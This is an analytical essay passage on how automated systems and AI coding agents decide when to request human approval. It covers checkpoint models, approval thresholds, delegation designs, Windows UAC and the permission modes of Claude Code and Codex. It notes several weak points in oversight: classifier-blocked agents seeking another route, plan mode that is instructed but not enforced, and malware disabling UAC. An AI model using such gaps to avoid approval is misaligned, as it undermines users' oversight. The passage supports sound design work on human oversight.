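The rule belongs to a tradition that *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) helped establish. The paper's example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

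The choice depends on how good each outcome would be for the user, on a scale from 0 to 1. The following values are invented for illustration:

| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, acting is worth *p* on average, asking is worth 0.7 + 0.1*p*, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.7*p*. Doing nothing is best when *p* is below 37.5%, asking is best from there up to about 78%, and acting is best above that. These two thresholds separate three options in the same way that the best alerting threshold separates two.

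Horvitz also points out that these values change with the user's attention. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted question might be worth only 0.5. The range in which asking is best then shrinks to between 50% and 71%. In some of the cases where the software would have asked, it now stays silent, and in others it acts without asking.

LookOut asked people what they wanted, which they could be expected to know. An approval request requires them to find a fault in someone else's work, so the calculation needs their catch rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) accounts for this through the expert's expected loss. Its rule is to hand a decision to an expert when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. In the example, the model's expected loss is 72 seconds and asking adds 15. The total is 36 + 15 = 51 seconds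 with the better reader and 62 + 15 = 77 seconds with the worse one. The survey adds that handing over is most useful before the agent commits to something it can't undo.

### Checkpoints in a long task

An agent that books a trip or edits a set of images may take dozens of steps, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it. The value of a checkpoint therefore depends on where the other checkpoints are, which the rule for a single request leaves out. *When Should Users Check?* offers a model for this situation. It grew out of sessions in which eight people each supervised agents on five tasks. When something went wrong, they usually followed the same pattern:

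1. **Confirm.** The user compares the current result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose.** If it is wrong, they go through the steps in order until they find the first error.
3. **Correct.** They tell the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats that step and everything after it.

Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next checkpoint comes after step *j*. Let B(*i*) be the expected time still needed after step *i* if all later checkpoints are in the best places. The expected time with the next checkpoint at *j* is then:

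T(*i*, *j*) = confirm + P(no error up to *j*) × B(*j*) + the sum, over each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of P(first error is at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × diagnose + correct + (*j* − *m* + 1) × redo + B(*m* − 1)]

Each confirmation takes the user's time, whether or not there is an error. If all the steps are correct, the task continues from step *j*. If the first error is at step *m*, the user inspects every step from the last checkpoint up to *m*, and the agent redoes the steps from *m* to *j*. Only the steps before *m* count as confirmed, because the repeated steps could also go wrong.

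The solution works backwards from the end of the task, where nothing remains to be done. In a five-step task where the last step is 85% reliable and each confirmation, inspection and repeated step takes one unit of time, B(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + B(4)), so B(4) is about 1.5. The equation leaves out correction time because the user has to correct each error wherever the checkpoints are. Once B(4) is known, the software can compare the possible checkpoints after step 3, then after step 2, and so on back to the start.

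The paper's example has five steps with reliabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. The formula gives these results:

| Steps confirmed so far | Best next checkpoint | Expected time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | After step 2 | 7.5 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| 1–2 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| 1–3 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| 1–4 | After step 5 | 1.5 |

If all goes well, the user checks after steps 2 and 5. The early check catches mistakes in the two least reliable steps before the agent builds on them. If the user finds a mistake in step 2, only step 1 counts as confirmed, and the next checkpoint moves to step 3. Checking only at the end would take 9.7 units on average, and checking after every step would take 9.0. These figures exclude the agent's first run through the five steps, which takes the same time under any schedule.

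Each step in the model can also have its own reliability and timing. In a simulated 16-step task, the researchers made steps 6 to 9 only 75% reliable, and the best schedule had more of its checkpoints there. When they made confirmation slower towards the end of a task, the later checkpoints moved further apart.

### The experiment with 48 people

The researchers then compared the model's checkpoints with a single confirmation at the end. Each of 48 people supervised a simulated agent on three types of task: an 8-step shopping task, a 12-step image-editing task and a 16-step task in the cooking game Overcooked. Everyone did each type once with checkpoints and once without, in an order that varied between participants. The content differed between the two attempts, but the agent worked at the same speed and made the same mistake at the same point.

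Checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 seconds to 228.86. The reduction was 17.44% for shopping, 7.46% for image editing and 15.64% for Overcooked. Confirmations took longer in total, but each took 38% less time because there were fewer steps to consider, and there was less to diagnose and redo.

Most of the benefit came from early errors. Checkpoints reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it went wrong late. A late error leaves little to redo, so the earlier checkpoints only add time.

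Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred checkpoints, seven preferred to confirm at the end, and two had no preference. Most participants (77%) disagreed that checkpoints disrupted their work.

The published statistics for Overcooked are slightly inconsistent. The test implies 41 pairs of trials instead of 48, and the overall averages can be reproduced only with about 22. This matters little for the main result, because weighting the three tasks equally still gives a saving of about 14%.

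### What the experiment leaves open

The 13.54% comes from the six of each participant's seven trials that contained an error. Each participant did the error-free trial under only one of the two arrangements. At the reliabilities the researchers assumed, about a third of the tasks would have had no errors, and in those a checkpoint can only add time.

As a rough correction, suppose checkpoints save the measured 36 seconds in a task with an error but add two 10-second confirmations to an error-free task. If a third of tasks are error-free, the average saving falls to about 17 seconds. It disappears once fewer than about 36% of tasks contain an error. Some real tasks would contain more than one error, which would favour checkpoints, but the measured saving is still better read as the benefit in a task with an error than as the average benefit per task.

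The frequent errors may also have influenced people's preferences. Someone who has just seen an agent fail in six tasks out of seven has good reason to want checkpoints, but might find them tiresome after a month in which the agent rarely failed.

The model weighed confirmations against repeated work only by the time they took. Participants spent much of each trial waiting, since execution made up 78% of the average trial and confirmation and diagnosis together took 22%. They watched a screen announcing that the agent was working, so they had to wait through any repeated work. Someone who does other work in the meantime is less affected by a redo but has to switch tasks at each checkpoint. If they are away from the desk, the agent also stands idle until they return. The model could account for this by giving confirmations a greater weight, but the experiment didn't measure how much greater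 it should be.

Another assumption in the model is that a user who looks at a wrong result always recognises it. In the sessions with eight people, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, even though they were thinking aloud for a researcher. A missed error can also mislead later diagnosis, because the model treats everything before a confirmed checkpoint as correct. If the user approves step 6 without noticing that step 4 was wrong, a later diagnosis will begin at step 7 and miss the cause.

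The only alternative to the model's schedule that participants tried was confirming at the end. The researchers compared other schedules in simulation, running each one 5,000 times with checkpoints at random steps. Schedules with very few or very many checkpoints were slow. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than random placement with the best number of checkpoints. So when every step is about equally reliable, most of the gain comes from choosing a sensible number of checkpoints, and a designer without good data on each step could get close to the model's speed by spacing them evenly. Participants using a fixed interval might therefore have done almost as well as those using the model.

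### How accuracy changes the spacing

The study assumed that agents would complete each step correctly 87.5% of the time in shopping, 91% in image editing and 93% in Overcooked, based on trial runs with the agents of the time. The researchers justified this range by noting that 90% reliability per step gives about a 35% chance of completing ten steps correctly, close to the roughly 30% success rate that benchmarks then reported. They cited GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which are now several generations old, as examples of models that struggled with long tasks.

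In the researchers' simulation of a 16-step task, agents that were at most 70% reliable needed a checkpoint after nearly every step. The number of checkpoints needed fell quickly above 80% reliability, and at 99% a single confirmation at the end was best.

When errors are rare, a short formula gives nearly the same answer as the full model. With a checkpoint every *n* steps, confirmation costs confirm/*n* per step. An error then costs, on average, (*n* + 1)/2 inspections and the same number of repeated steps. The total is lowest when:

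*n* ≈ √(2 × confirm / (error rate × (diagnose + redo)))

The table uses the researchers' image-editing values of 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one:

| Reliability per step | Best spacing | Chance of no error in 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | About 4 steps | 22% |
| 98% | About 9 steps | 72% |
| 99% | About 12 steps | 85% |
| 99.9% | About 39 steps | 98% |

Because of the square root, the spacing between checks should double only when the agent's error rate falls to a quarter of its previous level. A user who checks half as often each time the error rate halves would be reducing oversight too fast.

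The model assumes that redoing the work repairs any error, so "one check at the end" should not be read as a safety recommendation for accurate agents. If step 9 sends an email to the wrong person, a check at step 16 comes too late, however accurate the agent is. The rule for a single request applies to step 9 instead. The researchers acknowledge that mistakes can cost money, cause harm or be irreversible, and suggest that future versions should require checkpoints before high-stakes actions, whatever the estimated accuracy.

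Participants wanted checks based more on a task's importance than on the agents' accuracy. They wanted more checks for tasks like trip planning and fewer for groceries, although the agents often failed at filling a shopping cart. A schedule based only on error rates would therefore put the most checks where some users least expect them.

### Setting a cost instead of an interval

An operator could control such a model by setting a time penalty for each interruption, and the software would calculate when to ask. With the values in the table, an agent that is 91% reliable should stop for confirmation about every 4 steps. If a busy operator raises the penalty from 10 seconds to 40, the interval doubles to about 8 steps.

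This setting means the same thing when the work changes. If the same operator moves to a task where the agent is 99% reliable, the spacing increases to about 25 steps without further adjustment. A dial set to "every 8 steps" would stay at 8 until the operator noticed that the agent had improved.

In the checkpoint model, an error occurs and needs fixing wherever the checkpoints are, so a fixed penalty for each error would not change the schedule, just as the correction time does not. Only losses that grow while the error goes unnoticed make an earlier check worthwhile. An operator might therefore state how much harm each further step would do after something has gone wrong, rather than how bad the error is overall. Making those steps four times as harmful halves the spacing between checkpoints, from about 4 steps to 2. For a single action that the person can still stop, however, the whole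 loss counts.

LookOut already let users specify how good or bad each outcome was, and calculated the two thresholds from their answers. Users who found that too abstract could set the thresholds directly. Horvitz describes the options but not how well people used them. If software did the arithmetic, people would avoid the trouble that students in the factory simulation had weighing costs, but they would still have to assign a number to how bad an interruption is.

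### Pricing a question in recent work

Several papers from 2026 present agents that weigh an explicit penalty for asking the user a question. They mostly cover clarifying questions, such as which flight the user prefers, but the calculation has the same structure for approval requests.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model estimate how much knowing the answer to a question would improve its final choice, on average. The model asks only if this gain exceeds a penalty *c* for asking. Suppose it is 70% sure which of two options the user wants. If the right choice scores 1, asking gains it 0.3, and if the right choice scores 10, asking gains it 3. The same uncertainty can therefore justify a question in a medical diagnosis but not in a guessing game.

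This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions across guessing games, diagnosis, flight booking and shopping. Dong and colleagues say it has no parameters to tune, but someone still has to supply *c*. They tried several values and did not ask users to choose one, so the results support the calculation more than they support a control that lets users set *c*.

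*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to compare settings when nobody knows how much a user's attention is worth. Each question adds one unit of burden, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to another if it was not worth asking. The total value of a session is the task reward minus λ times this burden, where λ is how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit. Two policies are equally good at some value of λ, and users with a higher λ should prefer the policy that asks less.

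Limiting agents to between one and three questions reduced the attention cost by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the reward. On average, the reward fell from 49.4 to 44.7 and the attention cost from 29.5 to 13.7, both on 100-point scales. The limit therefore breaks even when a point of attention is worth about 0.3 points of reward. An interface could show operators a limit on questions with this exchange rate beside it, which is easier to judge than λ alone.

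The users in these sessions were simulated. Real people judged pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, and their judgments matched the calculated effort in 75% of the cases where they saw a difference. That supports this measure of effort, but nobody has shown that people would choose a sensible λ.

With several agents, the burden of asking also depends on which other agents are waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a person who answers questions from several agents, with separate penalties for the notification, the answer and each task's delay. An agent can search its records for the missing information, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

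Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is an even chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time when it's there. The chance of success then falls from 25% on the first search to 17% on the second and 10% on the third. At some point it becomes better to ask. An agent with plenty of other work may do well to ask sooner, but only if the request is non-blocking, so that the person can answer while the agent keeps working.

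Wang and colleagues prove that no method of ranking each agent's question separately is always optimal. Their method accounts for how pairs of tasks delay each other. Across 864 synthetic cases, its results were within 0.07% of the optimum on average and 18% to 31% better than those of three common rules. For these figures, they assumed that the person always answers correctly and that the software has accurate probabilities of each search succeeding. The method also did better in a follow-up with language-model agents, but neither test measured people's attention.

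### Learning when to ask from people's choices

Software could also infer how disruptive an interruption is from what people do. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) trained web agents to collect preferences for later tasks. Without a penalty for asking, the agents asked 1.79 times as many questions. They learned slightly more, but the overall benefit fell once the extra questions were counted.

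*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) looks at how far a shopping agent may go towards a purchase without asking. It uses 15 people's judgements on 270 cases and treats the limit as something to learn for each person. An agent that predicts tastes well could still be wrong about permission, because knowing that someone likes wide shoes doesn't establish that it may buy a pair. The participants judged descriptions of cases, and people may set a different limit when their own money is at stake.

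Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) come closest to a test with real behaviour in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. They recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent and noted each time someone stepped in. People stepped in to correct mistakes, add preferences they had not mentioned, and get past pages the agent couldn't handle. Some intervened often, some intervened early and briefly, some took over late and did not hand control back, and others hardly intervened at all.

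The researchers trained models to predict when a user would next intervene, so that the agent would ask at that point and otherwise continue. The trained models' prediction scores were 61.4% to 63.4% higher than those of untrained models, and users rated the resulting agent 36.8% more useful. The usefulness result is preliminary because it compares 20 people's ratings with their own earlier ratings, without a separate group using the old agent at the same time. The researchers also excluded people who rarely intervened from the training and test data, so the results provide little evidence about users who would want the fewest requests.

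A model trained this way learns when people step in, which may differ from when they should. If someone repeatedly overlooks a certain kind of error, the records contain no interventions at those points, and the agent learns to continue. It would then ask least often about the mistakes that the user is worst at noticing. Training on the eventual outcome of each step as well as on the interventions could reduce this problem, if someone finds out which steps were wrong.

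## Forms the control can take

Operators rarely see the calculation that decides when automation asks. They see a dial, a list of rules or a few named levels, and the form of the control determines which requests they can avoid. This table covers six common forms:

| Form | What the operator sets | What triggers a request | What runs unasked | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time interval** | Minutes between requests | The clock | Everything between two requests | The planner makes many changes in a burst before the next request |
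| **Count of steps** | Number of changes between requests | A counter | Every change in between | A trivial change counts as much as a serious one |
| **Risk threshold** | How much estimated risk to accept | A risk score above the threshold | Changes with low scores | A serious change gets a low score |
| **Rules by type of action** | Which types need approval | A change of a listed type | Every other type | A serious change belongs to a type that nobody listed |
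| **Named levels** | One of a few ready-made sets of rules | Whatever the designer put in that set | The rest | No level fits the work |
| **Veto window** | How long a change waits before going ahead | Every change, or every change of a chosen type | Any change the operator doesn't stop in time | The operator is looking elsewhere |

### One planner under all six forms

Suppose an automated planner manages a delivery company's vans and makes 40 changes in an hour, one every 90 seconds. Three of them, placed at random among the 40, are hard to reverse: giving up a hired van, cancelling a customer's booking and sending a van onto a ferry. Except under the veto window, each request covers only the planner's next change, and the planner waits for an answer. Most of the settings below produce about eight requests an hour, so that the results depend on the form of control rather than the number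 of requests.

| Form | Setting | Requests in the hour | Hard-to-reverse changes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time interval | Every 7.5 minutes | 8 | 0.6 of 3 on average |
| Count of steps | Every 5 changes | 8 | 0.6 of 3 on average |
| Risk threshold | Halfway between the average scores of the two kinds of change | 8.4 on average | 2.5 of 3 on average |
| Rules by type | Customers' bookings and hired vans | 7 | 2 of 3 |
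| Named levels | "Everything", "Important changes" or "Nothing" | 40, 7 or 0 | 3, 2 or 0 |
| Veto window | 60 seconds for every change | 40 notices, none needing an answer | All 3, if the operator is looking |

The timer and the counter each select one change in five, regardless of what the change does. Each has about a 50% chance of missing all three hard-to-reverse changes, calculated as (32 × 31 × 30) / (40 × 39 × 38). The two methods give the same results only while the planner works at a steady pace. If it makes all 40 changes in the first half hour, the timer produces four requests in that time and the counter still produces eight.

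Both would do better if the planner held its changes back and presented them five at a time. The operator would then be asked to approve all three hard-to-reverse changes, but would have to find them among 40, and some changes would wait six minutes. If the planner made the changes first and showed them afterwards, the operator would see all three too late to refuse them.

The risk threshold does much better for the same number of requests. The figures are based on a d′ of 2, as in the earlier example, so the planner asks for approval on about 84% of the hard-to-reverse changes and 16% of the others. But they also depend on the score measuring how hard a change is to reverse. A planner that scores only the chance of a mistake might give the ferry a low score because it is plainly the fastest route.

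The rules by type cover the one hired van and six changes to customers' bookings, five of which only move a delivery by a few minutes. The ferry goes ahead without approval because the software classes it as an ordinary change of route. Adding a rule about ferries would cover all three with eight requests, the best result in the table, but the operator would have to think of ferries beforehand. In the vehicle simulation, the designers wrote the rule about weapon launches, so operators didn't have to think of it.

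With named levels, an operator who worries about ferries has to choose "Everything" and answer 33 more requests to catch one more change. Coding agents' permission settings reduce this problem by combining levels with individual rules.

The veto window announces every change and requires no answer, but the operator can miss notices. If the operator glances at the screen every five minutes, a one-minute notice has about a one in five chance of being seen, so the operator sees 0.6 of the three changes on average, no more than with the timer. To guarantee that the operator sees every notice, the window has to be at least as long as the longest gap between glances. Here that means a five-minute window, which would delay every change by five minutes. Silence also gives the planner no way to distinguish an operator who agrees from one who has left the room.

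### Stating limits in advance

An operator can tell the planner beforehand what it may decide alone, instead of choosing when it should stop. Miller (2005), in *Delegation Architectures*, compares this to a manager delegating work to staff. The manager sets the agenda, and the subordinate decides how to carry it out within what Miller calls a "window of control authority". They can agree on check-ins, such as having the subordinate ask before using a particular resource. The manager's workload falls as the manager delegates more authority.

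Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, each with a matching duty for the automation. The examples here apply them to the delivery vans:

| Instruction | Example | The planner's duty |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Deliver every parcel by 6 p.m. | Reach it by any means available, or report that it can't |
| A plan | Do the northern round, then the southern one | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
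| Things to avoid | Do not use ferries | Avoid them, or report that it can't |
| Things to include | Keep two vans at the depot until noon | Do them, or report that it can't |
| Priorities, or a "policy" | A late parcel is worse than an hour of extra driving | Get the best result by that measure |

The duty to report serves the same purpose as an approval request, but it arises only when the work no longer fits the agreement. A policy alone includes no such duty. It ranks outcomes from better to worse, so the planner can always pick the best one available, however bad, without consulting the operator.

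Suppose the operator forbids the planner to give up vans, cancel bookings or use ferries. The planner makes the other 37 changes without asking and reports only when it finds no way to do the job within the limits, which happens at most three times and perhaps never. If ferries needed approval instead, the planner would stop each time before using one. Under a limit, it looks for another route first. However, the operator might have preferred the ferry to a two-hour detour, and may never learn that the planner considered it.

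Stating limits also takes time. If an operator needs two minutes to state them and 15 seconds to answer a request, the limits save time only if they prevent more than eight requests.

A limit on outcomes can cover more cases than a list of action types. For example, "Keep two vans at the depot" applies to any change that would leave fewer than two, including kinds of change the operator never thought of. But the planner has to predict the consequences of each change correctly, whereas a rule based on action type only requires it to recognise what it is about to do.

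The vehicle simulation described by Cummings and colleagues includes a small agreement of this sort. Before the mission, the operator chooses whether each vehicle should stay near its last task or search for new targets when it has spare time, and the vehicle then follows that choice.

### The Playbook

Miller's best-known design is the Playbook, named after the book of set moves that a sports team learns. A coach can call a complicated move in a word or two because the players already know its parts. The software equivalent is a shared task model, a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks that the operator and the planner both use. In a prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft, the operator worked as follows:

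1. **Choose a play.** The prototype offered three types of mission, including "Airfield Denial". The planner knew from the task model that this meant flying in, attacking and flying out.
2. **Fill in what the play requires.** For this mission, the operator had to give a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.
3. **Add detail where it matters.** The operator could open any subtask and specify, for instance, whether the aircraft should fly in formation or spread out.
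4. **Hand over the rest.** A "Finish Plan" button let the planning software complete the plan or report that it was impossible, for example because the target was too far away for the fuel available.

According to Miller, an operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. This fits the steps above, with one selection for the play and one for each of the four required points. This count doesn't measure how good the plan is or how often the aircraft interrupt the operator afterwards.

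The prototypes accepted plans and things to include. Miller thought the design could also handle goals and things to avoid, but had not built either as of 2005. Things to avoid are the kind of instruction closest to an approval setting. Miller had also only proposed the part of the system that would monitor a mission in flight and report when a plan was likely to fail. Miller's group did build a policy system for sharing out battlefield communications capacity. It gave each rule a value and compared possible outcomes by adding up the values of the rules each outcome satisfied or broke.

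The group also built Playbook prototypes for mobile robots, for mixed teams of unmanned vehicles and for a game called RoboFlag. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007), Miller and Parasuraman later argued that delegation could improve a system's performance while keeping the operator's workload manageable. They illustrated this with the aircraft-planning interface and a scenario of its use. The illustration shows that the idea is workable but doesn't measure either benefit.

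Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, write that the Playbook succeeded in an experimental setting, but that choosing from ready-made plays may be too restrictive when a mission is complex and uncertain. Miller's design partly addresses this, because the operator can change the details of a play down to the simplest manoeuvre. But the combat aircraft prototype did not let operators create a new top-level play, so it had no play for situations outside its three mission types.

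### Changing what the planner aims for

The experiment that let operators change the planner's goals aimed at better plans, not at fewer requests.

The fixed planner tried to complete as many tasks as possible, weighted by priority, while wasting little time between them. The adjustable versions let operators choose which of five goals mattered: covering area, carrying out search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Selected goals had a weight of 1 in the planner's score, and deselected goals had a weight of 0.05. Deselecting the goal of destroying hostile targets instead set its weight to 0, so that the planner would not schedule attacks the operator had not called for. Clare and colleagues offered only "on" and "off" because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to where it started, a concern the dial experiment also raised.

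Ten people used each version: fixed goals, one goal at a time, or any combination of goals. Each person flew two 20-minute missions. The rules of engagement, which set what to prioritise and when to fire, stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other.

The overall results showed no clear benefit, but several narrower measures differed between the versions:

- **Following intelligence reports.** Both adjustable groups were more accurate than the fixed group at relabelling unknown targets as hostile or friendly (p = 0.003 for combined goals and 0.019 for single goals).
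- **Answering questions about the mission.** The group that could combine goals was the most accurate. One of its two comparisons gave p = 0.013 and the other 0.057, though the paper is inconsistent about which was which.
- **Responding to messages.** In the mission with changing orders, operators who could combine goals answered faster than the fixed group at both of the moments when the researchers measured this. There was no such difference in the other mission.
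- **Pursuing one order.** The single-goal group's advantage in finding targets appeared in the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when the order was to search.

The researchers interpreted the first three results as signs of better awareness and spare mental capacity. That is plausible, since choosing goals makes an operator think about them. But the researchers made many comparisons with only ten people per group, so a few positive results are weaker evidence than if those had been the only comparisons.

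Choosing goals also added to the operators' work. Operators limited to one goal changed it 28.3 times per mission on average, or about once every 42 seconds, compared with 12.4 changes for those who could combine goals. An interface that lets operators express what they want in one step can therefore save them many later corrections.

All the rule violations came from three of the ten operators in the single-goal group, who destroyed a hostile target when their orders forbade it. If three violators were picked at random from the 30 operators, the chance that all three would be in that group is about 3%. The weapon-launch floor was in force throughout, so these operators must have approved launches they should have refused. The researchers could not tell whether inexperience, poor training or the design caused the violations. A planner devoted entirely to destroying targets may make the next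 launch look like the obvious step.

People didn't always make their best plans with the level of control they preferred. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forest and others in which six people planned missions for unmanned aircraft. The participants rated the interface with the most control over the goals highest, but they made the best plans, judged by mission time and target value, with an interface that lacked that control. They may have cared about things those two measures left out, such as risk.

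In the delivery example, the operator could tell the planner to favor changes that are easy to reverse. It might then find a reversible alternative to the ferry and make two hard-to-reverse changes instead of three. That would leave fewer decisions to check, but the planner could still choose a hard-to-reverse change if it saved enough time. An operator who wants certainty also needs a limit or an approval rule.

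### The Windows User Account Control slider

With Windows 7, Microsoft brought a control over approval requests to a mass market. Its predecessor, Windows Vista, had introduced User Account Control (UAC), which asks for permission before a program or user makes a system-wide change, such as installing software. About 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator rights, so without such a check any program could do whatever its user could. Vista dimmed the screen and showed the request on a separate "secure desktop", where other programs could not fake an answer.

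Ben Fathi (2008), then a Microsoft vice president, reports in the post *User Account Control* that Vista's requests for approval appeared in 50% of sessions in the first months after release and later in 33%. A session runs from logging on to logging off, or for a day at most. Much of the drop came from other companies rewriting their software, which reduced the interruptions without users changing any setting. The number of different programs and tasks that triggered a request fell from 775,312 to 168,149.

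People did not become more selective when they saw fewer requests. Home users with administrator rights approved 89% of requests in the original Vista and 91% after its first major update. Fathi worried that people were answering out of habit, though, as with Claude Code's prompts, a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. In one laboratory study, only 13% of participants could explain specifically why they had seen a request, and some didn't remember seeing one. With redesigned requests that showed where a file came from, the figure rose to 83%. Fathi doesn't say how many people took part in either test, but the gap suggests that wording can matter a great deal even if the frequency stays the same.

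Vista in effect offered two settings, everything or nothing, and made the second hard to find. Fathi promised users more control over the range of requests, and Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* (2009) describes the four levels that resulted:

| Level | What triggers a request |
|---|---|
| Always notify | Any system-level change |
| Notify when programs make changes (the default) | Changes by programs, such as installing software, but not the user's own changes to Windows settings |
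| The same, without the secure desktop | The same changes, but other software might be able to fake the answer |
| Never notify | Nothing |

The four levels provide only three prompt frequencies, because Windows asks for approval equally often at the second and third. Those two differ in how well Windows protects the answer, which a user looking for fewer interruptions could easily miss. Some readers of the announcement said the difference confused them.

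A level's name also doesn't specify exactly which actions require approval. Microsoft described "Always notify" as Vista's behaviour, but its *Changes in User Account Control* lists some everyday actions, such as changing personalization settings, that produced fewer requests at that level than in the updated Vista. Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* reports the company's estimate of the overall reduction.

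*Update on UAC* (Jon DeVaan, 2009) describes a Microsoft study that compared two of the levels among people using a test version of Windows 7. Half were on "Always notify" and half on the level that became the default. People found the requests irritating once they saw more than two in a session. They saw more than two in one session in 6.7 on "Always notify" and one in 24 on the default. The rate of malware infections, measured by how often Microsoft's security software removed something, did not differ meaningfully between the two groups.

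The reduction in irritating sessions is large, but the malware result is weaker evidence. DeVaan doesn't give the group sizes, and infections may have been too rare to compare. If 1% of one group and 2% of the other were infected, a study would need about 2,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study also couldn't count malware that the security software didn't find. Both levels asked before software was installed, which DeVaan considers the most useful moment, so the study is best read as evidence that the requests Microsoft removed had little value. It isn't evidence about what happens to people who choose "Never notify".

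Because the default didn't require approval for changes to Windows settings, including the slider itself, a malicious script could imitate the user and turn the requests off. DeVaan at first defended the design, arguing that malware would already have to be running. Many readers replied that they wanted just one more request, for changes to the slider. The Register (2009) reported that within days Microsoft agreed to require consent for any change to the slider, even at "Never notify".

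### Which forms researchers have compared

Most direct comparisons test different settings of the same form of control. The first vehicle experiment compared three time intervals, and the checkpoint study compared calculated stopping points with a single check at the end. Wiczorek and Zirk compared a risk threshold that people chose with a fixed one. DeVaan's study compared two named levels, each a set of rules about types of action. The experiment on planner goals compared three ways of setting them, but didn't compare those with a control over requests.

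None of these studies had people do the same work under two forms of control, such as a timer and a risk threshold. The advantage of thresholds and type rules in the delivery example was therefore calculated from assumptions, not measured in an experiment. The evidence on veto windows is also indirect, because the survey of airline pilots recorded their preferences, not how many errors they would stop in time.

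A fair experiment would give every group about the same number of requests, plant the same hard-to-reverse changes and count how many each group stopped. It would also need to vary the planner's pace, because a timer and a step counter produce identical requests when the pace is steady.

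## Approval settings in AI coding agents

AI coding agents edit files, run commands and send data over networks, and users can usually decide which of these actions need approval. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both combine named approval levels with rules for specific types of action. Both companies have also added a second AI model that can answer approval requests for the user, and Claude Code now uses this feature by default.

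### How an agent settles whether to ask

Anthropic's documentation, as of late November 2026, gives the order in which Claude Code checks an action in auto mode. With some exceptions, the first step that applies settles the matter:

1. **Stored rules.** A deny rule blocks the action, an allow-rule lets it run, and an ask rule sends it to the user.
2. **Exempt actions.** If no rule matches, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without asking.
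3. **Review.** The classifier judges everything else. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way to do the job.

In manual mode, the user reviews the actions that the classifier reviews in auto mode, and also has to approve edits. Suppose an agent fixes a bug, then wants to run the project's tests and put the new version on a live website. If the user has an allow-rule for the test command, the tests run without a request for approval in either mode. In manual mode, the agent asks the user before updating the website, while in auto mode the classifier blocks the update unless the user has specifically asked for it.

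### The modes in Claude Code

Claude Code has six permission modes, and users can switch between most of them during a session by pressing two keys:

| Mode | What runs without a request | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Manual** | Reading project files, commands that change nothing | The user decides on each one |
| **Accept edits** | Also edits and common file commands in the project folder | The user decides on each one |
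| **Plan** | Research for the plan | Edits wait until the user approves the plan |
| **Auto** | Also edits in the project folder and whatever the classifier passes | The classifier blocks them |
| **Don't ask** | The same as manual mode, plus anything with an allow-rule | Claude Code refuses them |
| **Bypass permissions** | Nearly everything | A few still lead to a request or a refusal |

Only plan mode is built around approving a whole plan. It blocks edits during planning, except in terminal sessions where the user has made bypass mode available. In those sessions, the agent is instructed not to edit, but nothing stops it if it tries.

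A user who approves a plan also chooses the mode for the work that follows. The approval screen normally offers to start work in auto mode, to start with manual approval of each edit, or to keep planning. Someone who picks auto mode therefore agrees both to the plan and to stop reviewing most individual actions. Since users reject plans far more often than single actions, the plan may be the last request they read closely.

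A request about a shell command can include a similar option that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. This is convenient, but it offers users a choice about all later requests when they probably just want to get past the current one.

### Limits and requests in Codex

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate layers of control. The sandbox mode limits what Codex can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy decides when it has to ask. OpenAI's documentation from May 2026 lists three common policies, all of which concern actions and not plans:

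- **Untrusted:** Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set.
- **On request:** Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it.
- **Never:** Codex doesn't stop for approval.

The "never" policy is much less risky with a sandbox, because the sandbox still limits what the agent can do. OpenAI uses the name "full access" only for the combination of "never" and no sandbox.

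Another setting controls who answers approval requests. In May, requests went to the user by default. The alternative was Auto-review, which sends eligible requests to a separate AI agent. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged. Requests to let Codex operate other apps on the computer still go to the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

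Turning approval requests off can also restrict an agent. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026) describes a policy with separate switches for five kinds of request. When a user turns one off, Codex automatically refuses that kind of action. Claude Code's "don't ask" mode works the same way, so the agent sends no requests and can do very little that the user hasn't authorised beforehand. Bypass mode produces almost no requests either, but it lets the agent do almost anything.

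### Rules broad enough to allow almost anything

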